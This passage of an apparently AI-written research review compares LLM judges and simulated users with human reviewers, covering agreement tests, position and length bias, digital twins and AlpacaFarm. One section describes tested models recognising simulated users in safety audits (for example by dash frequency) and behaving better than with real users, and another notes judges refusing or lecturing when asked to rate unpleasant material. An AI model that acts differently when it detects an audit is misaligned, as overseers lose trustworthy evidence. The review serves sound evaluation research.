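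3. Calculate how often the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Check whether the model's result is significantly higher than the person's reduced result. If it is, the model beats that person.
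6. Repeat this for everyone, correcting for the number of tests. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats, and the model passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose the model and the person left out tie on 65 of 100 items, the model does better on 15, and the person does better on 20. The model then ties or wins on 0.80 of the items and the person on 0.85. The allowance for experts lowers the score the model has to beat to 0.65, and its lead of 0.15 is statistically significant. The allowance for crowdworkers lowers it only to 0.75, and a lead of 0.05 could easily be chance. The same figures would therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker. That is defensible on cost, but when mistakes are dangerous, it may be better to make experts harder to replace than crowdworkers.

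Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now superseded, on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. Most passed at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, while none passed on MT-Bench or at rating summaries. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed at rating summaries. Results also varied within a task. In describing skin lesions, for instance, models did well on colour but poorly on shape.

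Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on this test, for multiple-choice labels, always gives the majority answer. This is awkward for simulated supervisors, because a perfect simulator would disagree with the majority as often as a real person does. It would therefore only tie with the person left out, and would need the cost allowance to pass.

The original test also requires the same people to label many of the same items, which crowdworkers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoided this requirement by repeatedly drawing three human labels for each item and replacing one of them with the model's. The model passes if the swap doesn't increase disagreement by more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%) with the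 standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with whichever prompt worked best for each model. The second figure somewhat overstates the models' performance because they chose the prompts after seeing the results.

One dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But passing means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

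In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model made the panel agree more. This is useful if the aim is a clean set of labels, but a simulator that raises agreement understates how much people disagree. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. They also suggest testing models against separate groups of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but three of them failed against the Latinx annotators.

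### How high is agreement on different tasks?

The broadest comparison by task is JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. It contains 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people have judged. The researchers tested 11 models, all now superseded. GPT-4o was among the best, with an average kappa of 0.28 for categories and an average correlation of 0.50 for scores, but its results varied enormously:

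| What the judge assesses | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary examples | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Following instructions, deliberately tricky examples | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a phone conversation | correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
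| English–German translation (2020 data) | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The ceiling is the agreement between one person and the combined human verdict. On safety, GPT-4o agreed with people less than chance would predict. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' safety training, which can lead them to refuse or lecture when asked to rate unpleasant material. On scored tasks, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Models also agreed with people more when judging human writing than when judging machine-written text. This is a problem for simulated supervision, where the text to be judged is machine-written.

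Newer models judge very well when there is a clear answer to check. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol marked factual answers from four models and agreed with human markers 90% to 93% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. It ranked the four models in the same order as people did, although it overrated all of them slightly and its own answers the most. Norman and colleagues found similar kappas on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness: 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that judges one kind of task well may still judge another badly. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth out of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

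Agreement can also be high when people apply a detailed rubric. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether chatbot responses broke particular rules, and the AI judge's kappa with people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. Judging the quality of reasoning is harder. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI judges assessed explanations of how parts of a language model work. Their kappa with human annotators was 0.86 for task accuracy and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but 0.48 for whether the plan to validate the explanation was sound. The human annotators also agreed less with one another about the plans.

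On software tasks, He, Shan and colleagues found that newer models weren't consistently better than the older judges. They compared Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with people rating commit messages, the short notes programmers write about changes to code. For how well a message described the change, the models' alphas were 0.45 to 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41 but below the matched human figure of 0.65. For how well it explained the reason for the change, their alphas were 0.60 to 0.64, below both GPT-4's 0.75 and the human figure of 0.78. All three newer models used a prompt that the original study had selected for GPT-4, which may have lowered their agreement with people.

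Models can disagree with people even where people agree with each other, as Omar and colleagues found on a dataset about loneliness. Human alpha was 0.90, but replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to at most 0.61, and no model passed. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, where human alpha was only 0.72.

### Position, length and taking sides

AI judges also have systematic biases, such as position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of similar length, then swapped the order and asked again. The preferred summary changed in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the original article, and moving the article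 often changed which one they preferred. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 44% to 65% when judges could call a tie and had to assess each criterion before deciding.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal position bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, yet its choices between the first and second positions were 19 percentage points from an even split. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points from even. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that larger models and longer reasoning reduced the bias.

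The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was four points from an even split on MT-Bench, but when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second for 794 pairs and whichever came first for one. Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring one system, but the bias still adds noise.

Randomising does not reduce length bias. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons when length was uncontrolled and 57% after the researchers held every summary to a word limit. The study had no human verdicts, so some of the preference may have been justified, or people may have shared it. For a simulator, the relevant measure is how far its preference for length exceeds people's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found an excess of 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured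 length slightly less than people did. When people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between verdicts and differences in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study. The two studies used different judges, texts and prompts, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their result.

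Judges can also be too ready to take a side. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether it is better to have many friends or a few close ones. The models often gave neutral answers when asked directly. When they compared arguments for the two sides, the share of neutral verdicts on controversial questions fell by 79 to 96 percentage points, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Part of the reason may be that one argument was better written. Scoring the arguments separately produced a smaller fall, of 46 to 68 points. On questions with data on how people's answers split, the judges with the most one-sided verdicts were furthest from the human distribution.

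Newer models have replaced these, and the tendency isn't universal. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could reply "Unknown/Hard to Say". They gave this answer more often when the three human annotators disagreed. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model gave this answer while the person took a side. Both studies offered a neutral option, so its availability can't explain the difference, but the models in the legal study were answering questions about a text rather than choosing a winner between two arguments.

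## How do simulated people behave differently from real ones?

A person and a language model can judge a fixed piece of text the same way and still behave very differently in a conversation. This matters for supervision because reviewers often question the model they are supervising, point out its mistakes and decide when to stop, which changes the output they judge. The most detailed evidence comes from customer service, where researchers have had real and simulated customers talk to the same AI agent (a language model that can take actions, such as changing a booking).

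### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models playing customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In one task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The researchers had 451 people play the customers, chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and fill in a survey about it. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Three separate groups of people covered every task, which let the researchers measure how much people differ from one another.

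The researchers combined their results into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four of them cover how customers behave: communication style, how much information they give at a time, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these scores averages several habits. If a simulator shows a habit at rate M and people show it at rate H, the score for that habit is

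100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

The fifth score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth is 100 minus the average difference between models' and people's ratings of the same conversations, as a percentage of the rating scale.

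| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 44.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 67.1 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 48.9 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 45.3 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **73.5** | **61.7** |

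DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. About 40% of the gap between it and people comes from communication style, such as how often someone types a dash. Style hardly matters in a reviewer. Ratings matter much more, and Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people on those, even though it is an old model with an index of only 61.8.

The human score for ratings also looks suspiciously high, because it implies that people's ratings differed by less than 3% of the scale. Individuals usually differ far more on questions like "Does the agent feel human-like?" The score may come from comparing group averages, in which case it isn't a fair upper limit for the models. Because the behaviour scores compare average rates, a simulator could also score well on them by playing the same average customer every time.

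### Easier customers with kinder opinions

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A real participant gave a name and postcode only when the agent asked, wasn't sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, confirmed everything the agent needed and finished in three. In another task, the agent and customer got confused about which booking to change. The real participant refused to confirm the change and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking, then told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had just questioned. A reviewer who did the same would be approving a doubtful action to keep the conversation pleasant.

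Simulated customers like this make the agent look better. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four models that researchers had specially trained to imitate people, including UserLM and HumanLM. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these models had trouble following the task instructions, since they weren't especially realistic in other ways.

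"Success" here means passing an automatic check of the final database, and people often disagreed with that check. They rated 70.6% of the cases that failed it as successful, and a third of the cases that passed it as failed or only partly successful. So the 14-point difference is a real effect of swapping the customer, but it doesn't measure customer satisfaction.

In the survey, Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than people, by 0.15 points, about whether the agent had completed the task. Because its ratings were too high on some questions and too low on another, subtracting the same amount from all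 of them wouldn't correct them.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by asking for a more difficult customer. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

| Habit | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
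| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The prompt improved the match with people on politeness and on how much the customer said at the start. But the standard simulator was already about as uncertain as people, so asking for more uncertainty made it too uncertain. Some of the fall in the index may be noise, because emotional messages were so rare that a drop from 1.3% to 0.7% is probably only a few messages. However, the gap in the agent's success also grew, from 18 to 29 points.

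### Whose behaviour does the simulator match?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. In an initial test without people, only the model that played the customer changed. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent.

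For the human study, they picked 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels came from the agent's success with simulated customers in five trial runs: 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap from simulation at each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
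| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

In the first row, the simulation predicted the agent's average success almost exactly, but it was still off by 13 points at a typical difficulty level. It underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and the errors cancelled out in the average.

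Chance may explain part of this. A task that the agent fails five times out of five isn't necessarily impossible, so the agent should succeed on some of the "0%" tasks even with the same simulator. Among US participants, it succeeded on 30.8% of those tasks. But this effect can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups did tasks from the same set.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference was statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55 (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between countries were not significant.

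The simulation was also misleading about why tasks failed. The researchers examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. Real customers most often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. Someone using the simulation to decide what to fix would focus on the agent's mistakes and miss most of the misunderstandings.

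Simulated customers were again too polite, using polite phrases in 39.2% of messages, while people used them in 19.9%. Telling the simulated customers to limit their politeness reduced the gap for some of the worst-predicted groups. A single narrow instruction may be safer than the long list GPT-5-mini received, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

### Reacting to bad work

A simulated reviewer is of little use if it stays satisfied when the work is bad. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested for this problem using shopping assistants for clothes. They secretly sent each participant to either a helpful assistant or one designed to misread keywords and search poorly. They collected more than 4,000 conversations, and participants later reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

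Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary for Google Research, describe three simulators based on Gemini models. One had only a prompt, another also saw similar human conversations as examples, and they fine-tuned the third on the human conversations. With the bad assistant, the simulator with only a prompt stayed polite and patient. The other two became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people did, even though their data came only from conversations with the good assistant.

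These simulators probably did better than UserLM and the other specially trained models did on τ-bench because they had learned from people doing the same task, while the τ-bench models had learned from different kinds of conversation. If so, it will be harder to simulate settings where no human data exists.

### Copies of particular people

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person, using a large amount of information about them. This might avoid the blandness of a generic simulated person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

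The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether people who answer higher than others tend to have twins that do too.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
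|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500+ questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra information improved the correlation but barely changed accuracy. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each twin is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they correctly show which person's answer is higher.

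An accuracy figure like 0.748 is less impressive than it seems, because random answers already score 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Models often got a low average error by answering as people in general do. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but even it captured individuals only in part.

A twin may also be better at inferring what a person thinks now than at predicting what would change their mind. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test in which models read interviews with 54 people and predicted their views on topics such as universal healthcare and public surveillance. The best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 77.6% of the time. The best accuracy in predicting their answers in new hypothetical situations was 68.6%, while people matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time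 when asked again two weeks later.

The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, but more interviewing didn't steadily help, and one model got slightly worse as the interviews went on. On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time, but its predictions of whether a person would change at all were only 49.4% accurate. Any simulated judge who listens to arguments needs to predict accurately whether the person would change.

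### Flatter groups, wider gaps between them

Simulated people tend to be too similar to one another. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) cites similar evidence from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025). In Wang and colleagues' studies, which involved 3,200 people with 16 demographic identities, language models misrepresented the groups and understated how much people within each group differ.

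Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents in a Pew Research Center study exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

A model that gives every simulated person the typical answer for their group removes disagreement within groups and can exaggerate the differences between them. Imagine two equally large groups, where 60% of the first and 40% of the second support a policy. If every simulated person gives their group's majority answer, support becomes 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100. Overall support is still 50%, so someone who checked only the total would miss both errors.

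Real simulations are less extreme than this, but they often get overall opinion wrong too. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that Pew's simulated surveys estimated overall opinion poorly and were particularly error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American opinion survey and also found weaknesses with subgroups, along with severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Peng and colleagues' twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A panel of simulated reviewers with varied demographic profiles could therefore look diverse but consist mostly of stereotypes, which would be less accurate for some groups than for others.

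### Why are simulated people like this?

Assistant training is the most obvious cause of the politeness. It is also the likely reason Naous and colleagues' simulated users slipped back into the assistant's role, and Meshi and Goldman blame it for simulators' unreasonable patience. But removing this training isn't enough to make simulators behave like people. UserLM, which started from a base model, used words like "definitely" in 10.6% of its τ-bench messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

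The sameness probably has more to do with averaging over people. If a model can't tell how an individual will answer, its safest guess is a typical answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to starting with a belief about people in general and updating it too little. On a scale from 0 to 1, their twins' answers were 0.252 away from those of the people they were meant to copy, 0.175 away from those of a model with no personal information, and 0.132 away from those of simulated people built from demographics alone.

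Excess knowledge is another problem, as earlier experiments with simulated schoolchildren and persona prompts showed. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. They also failed to show several well-known human biases, including the default effect, which is the tendency to keep a preselected option. They did show a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment, probably because they had learned the famous result from their training data. Simulated people can therefore follow textbook findings too closely in familiar situations and still be too rational in new ones.

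Some of the twins' biases are directly relevant to judging AI. They were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than people were. They also gave ideas lower creativity ratings because a human had written them. A simulated reviewer with that bias would be a poor choice for comparing human work with a model's.

### Right direction, wrong size

Simulations are much better at reproducing whether a treatment has an effect than how that effect varies. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites a large replication project in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from published psychology experiments, but 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect is stronger in some conditions or groups than in others. For example, a warning might help beginners more than experts.

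Hoq and Weninger's experiment is close to a test of an oversight aid. They had data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half also saw an AI-generated label assessing each headline. The researchers gave three models a description of each person, the same headlines and the same labels, then analysed the human and model answers in the same way.

| | Variation explained by showing labels | Extra trust in own side's headlines |
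|---|---|---|
| People | about 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | about 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 16.8% | about 0 |

Labels had a statistically significant effect on the ratings of people and of all three models, so a designer could have learned from any of the models that labels matter. But a designer who relied on Llama would have greatly overestimated the effect, which was very small in people. GPT-5.2 was close to people on both measures.

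Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models repeat nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the original effects, but the spread of their answers frequently differed from that of people's answers. Adjusting the settings that control randomness made the spread more realistic, and did so more reliably than asking the models to reason step by step.

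These successes partly depend on the questions being familiar. Published experiments may be in the training data, as the default effect illustrates. Opinion polls have the same problem. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, got within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters measure constantly. On newer or less prominent questions the error was as large as 12.8 points. (Their report comes from Verasight, a survey firm, which has a commercial interest in simulated respondents doing badly.)

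Still, a weak simulation can be as useful as answers from many real people. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with a conventional statistical model trained on real people's answers to the same question. The model needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation of 0.197. Even with 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the twins' correlation is low partly because human answers are hard to predict. But the twins estimated the average answer only about as well as asking ten real people would.

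Experts may not be able to tell in advance which simulated results to trust. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the team's experiments. The predictions for real people were consistent with the actual effects in all five experiments, but the predictions for their simulated twins were consistent in only two.

### Do stronger models simulate people better?

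GPT-5.2 did well on the headlines, but the other two models in that experiment were very small, so the result mostly shows that very weak models are bad simulators. Comparisons between capable models give less reason to expect that better models will solve the problem.

On τ-bench, the index rose with general ability only in the GPT family, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among Google's models it fell, from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 67.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.0. Peng and colleagues tried building their twins with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results. Verasight likewise found that o3 and GPT-5 were worse than GPT-4o mini at simulating survey respondents.

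Developers have since replaced all these models. Newer ones may simulate people better, but there is no strong reason to expect this unless someone trains them to do it. A more capable model can follow a complicated description of a person more closely, but it also has more knowledge to suppress, and developers have usually put more work into making it a good assistant.

Adding more simulated people doesn't help much either. When Morris and colleagues increased their sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A bigger sample reduces random error, and almost none of this error was random.

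### When the tested model can tell

Safety researchers also use simulated users in audits, where they check whether a model behaves badly in conversation. If the simulated user is unrealistic, the tested model may detect that it isn't talking to a real person. If it then behaves better than it would with real users, the audit will make it look safer than it is.

Meshi and Goldman report that a classifier trained on human and simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones with high confidence. Even the fine-tuned simulator, which reacted realistically to the bad assistant, was recognizable by its flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking.

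A single writing habit can help identify a simulated user. In the persona experiment on τ-bench, 59% of the standard simulator's messages contained a dash, compared with 1.7% of people's. If half of all users were simulated, a message with a dash would have about a 97% chance of coming from a simulator. If only one user in a hundred were simulated, the chance would still be about 26%. The prompt meant to make the customer more human raised the share of messages with a dash to 73%, which made dashes an even stronger clue.

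A classifier trained to spot simulated users has an easier task than a model in an audit, which has to notice them without being asked. Even if the model notices, it may not change its behaviour. Auditors can test recognition and behaviour separately by asking the model to sort real conversations from simulated ones, then checking whether it behaves differently in those it recognises as simulated. Removing dashes from the simulated user's messages would be easy, but a model could still recognise a simulated customer who never gets annoyed.

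## Do training methods developed on simulated feedback also work on human feedback?

A researcher with a new training method mainly wants to know whether it beats existing ones. Simulated feedback could rank the methods correctly even if the simulated reviewers are too polite and too alike, as long as these faults affect every method equally. The most direct test is to run each method twice, once on simulated feedback and once on human feedback, and see whether the same methods perform best. Dubois and colleagues did this with AlpacaFarm, which they built for choosing between methods rather than for producing a good chatbot.

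### The same methods on two sets of labels

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This starting model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair. To qualify, crowdworkers had to agree with the researchers more than 70% of the time on a test.

The simulator, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, chose between the same answers. Five of the annotators were prompts for GPT-4, four were for ChatGPT and four were for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and examples, and one asked GPT-4 to favour long answers while another asked it to favour short ones. To imitate people's inconsistency, the researchers replaced half of all verdicts with coin tosses, which also halved the cost. This flipped 25% of the verdicts, because a coin toss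 matches the original verdict half the time.

Four training methods went through both versions of the experiment:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF.
- Best-of-1024, which is best-of-n sampling with 1,024 answers.
- Expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers.
- Binary FeedME, which has no reward model and simply fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair.

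The researchers measured each model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its answer to Davinci003's on 805 test instructions. The simulated pool, without the flips, judged the models trained on simulated labels, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human labels.

| Model | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
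| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, no feedback | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B before fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The main result is a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two columns, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The correlation is this high partly because some of the models, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, are easy to tell apart. Among the six models that the researchers trained themselves, it is 0.94. Two of those six used no feedback, so only four methods test whether results from simulated feedback carry over to human feedback. Those four ranked in the same order in both columns, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance.

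Two other methods did badly with simulated feedback during development, so the researchers never tried them with people. The experiment therefore can't show whether either would have worked with human feedback.

The simulator put two pairs of models in the wrong order. People preferred the starting model to the one fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and the simulator ranked them the other way round, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The other reversal is harder to dismiss, because people slightly preferred PPO to ChatGPT while the simulated annotators put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for short answers, and the crowdworkers liked long ones. Dubois and colleagues don't consider this reversal a major mistake, because nobody would expect a 7B model to be much better than ChatGPT, but the simulator was meant to predict human preferences and got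 this one wrong. The simulated annotators also tended to favour text from the model they ran on. Nine of the 13 ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, which may be why both models did so much better in simulation.

The ranking of the methods transferred from simulation to people more reliably than the size of their improvements. PPO improved on the starting model by about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but 1.4 with people. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation and lost 6.4 points with people. Someone who relied on the simulator would have picked the best method but would not have learned that Binary FeedME made the model worse.

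### Why did the simulator need noise?

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority vote of three people 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the whole pool of 13 simulated annotators and 66% for another person. If agreement were the only criterion, there would be no reason to use the pool or randomize some of its choices.

The difference appeared when the researchers optimised harder. With human labels, win rates rose at first and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same rise and fall. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. A developer using that simulator would have thought it safe to keep optimising long after human raters had started to like the answers less.

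Dubois and colleagues think the main reason is how consistent the annotators were. They measured variance as the rate at which one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, 25% flipped | 0.43 |

A reward model can learn to imitate a very consistent annotator accurately, which leaves few errors for training to exploit. Noise makes the imitation less accurate. If 90% of annotators would prefer answer A, flipping a quarter of the verdicts lowers this to 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points between the two answers' scores, and a 70% preference to a gap of 0.85. The reward model's mistakes are then larger relative to the gap between answers, so the top-scoring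 answer out of 1,024 is more likely to be one it has overrated.

This probably also explains why some training settings didn't transfer. The researchers set PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model to 0.02 for human labels but 0.002 for simulated ones, so copying the simulated setting into human training would have made the penalty a tenth as strong. They attribute such differences to the scale of the reward model's scores.

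The researchers partly built the over-optimisation result into their simulation, so it was only partly a prediction. They tried randomly flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that made the win rate fall. The pool of 13 simulated annotators did not show the effect without flips, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips did, so the effect came mostly from the flips. The variance figures don't show how much noise is right either, because human variance is about halfway between that of the pool with flips, which over-optimised, and that of the pool without them, which didn't.

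Coin tosses are also equally random whether a choice is close or easy. The simulator in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses Bradley–Terry probabilities, which make it unpredictable on close choices and fairly consistent on easy ones.

### The more faithful simulator trained a worse model

If AlpacaFarm's noisy labels behave more like human labels, one might expect them to train a model that people like. They didn't. Dubois and colleagues had crowdworkers judge PPO models trained on each kind of label:

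| Training labels | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 | 43% |

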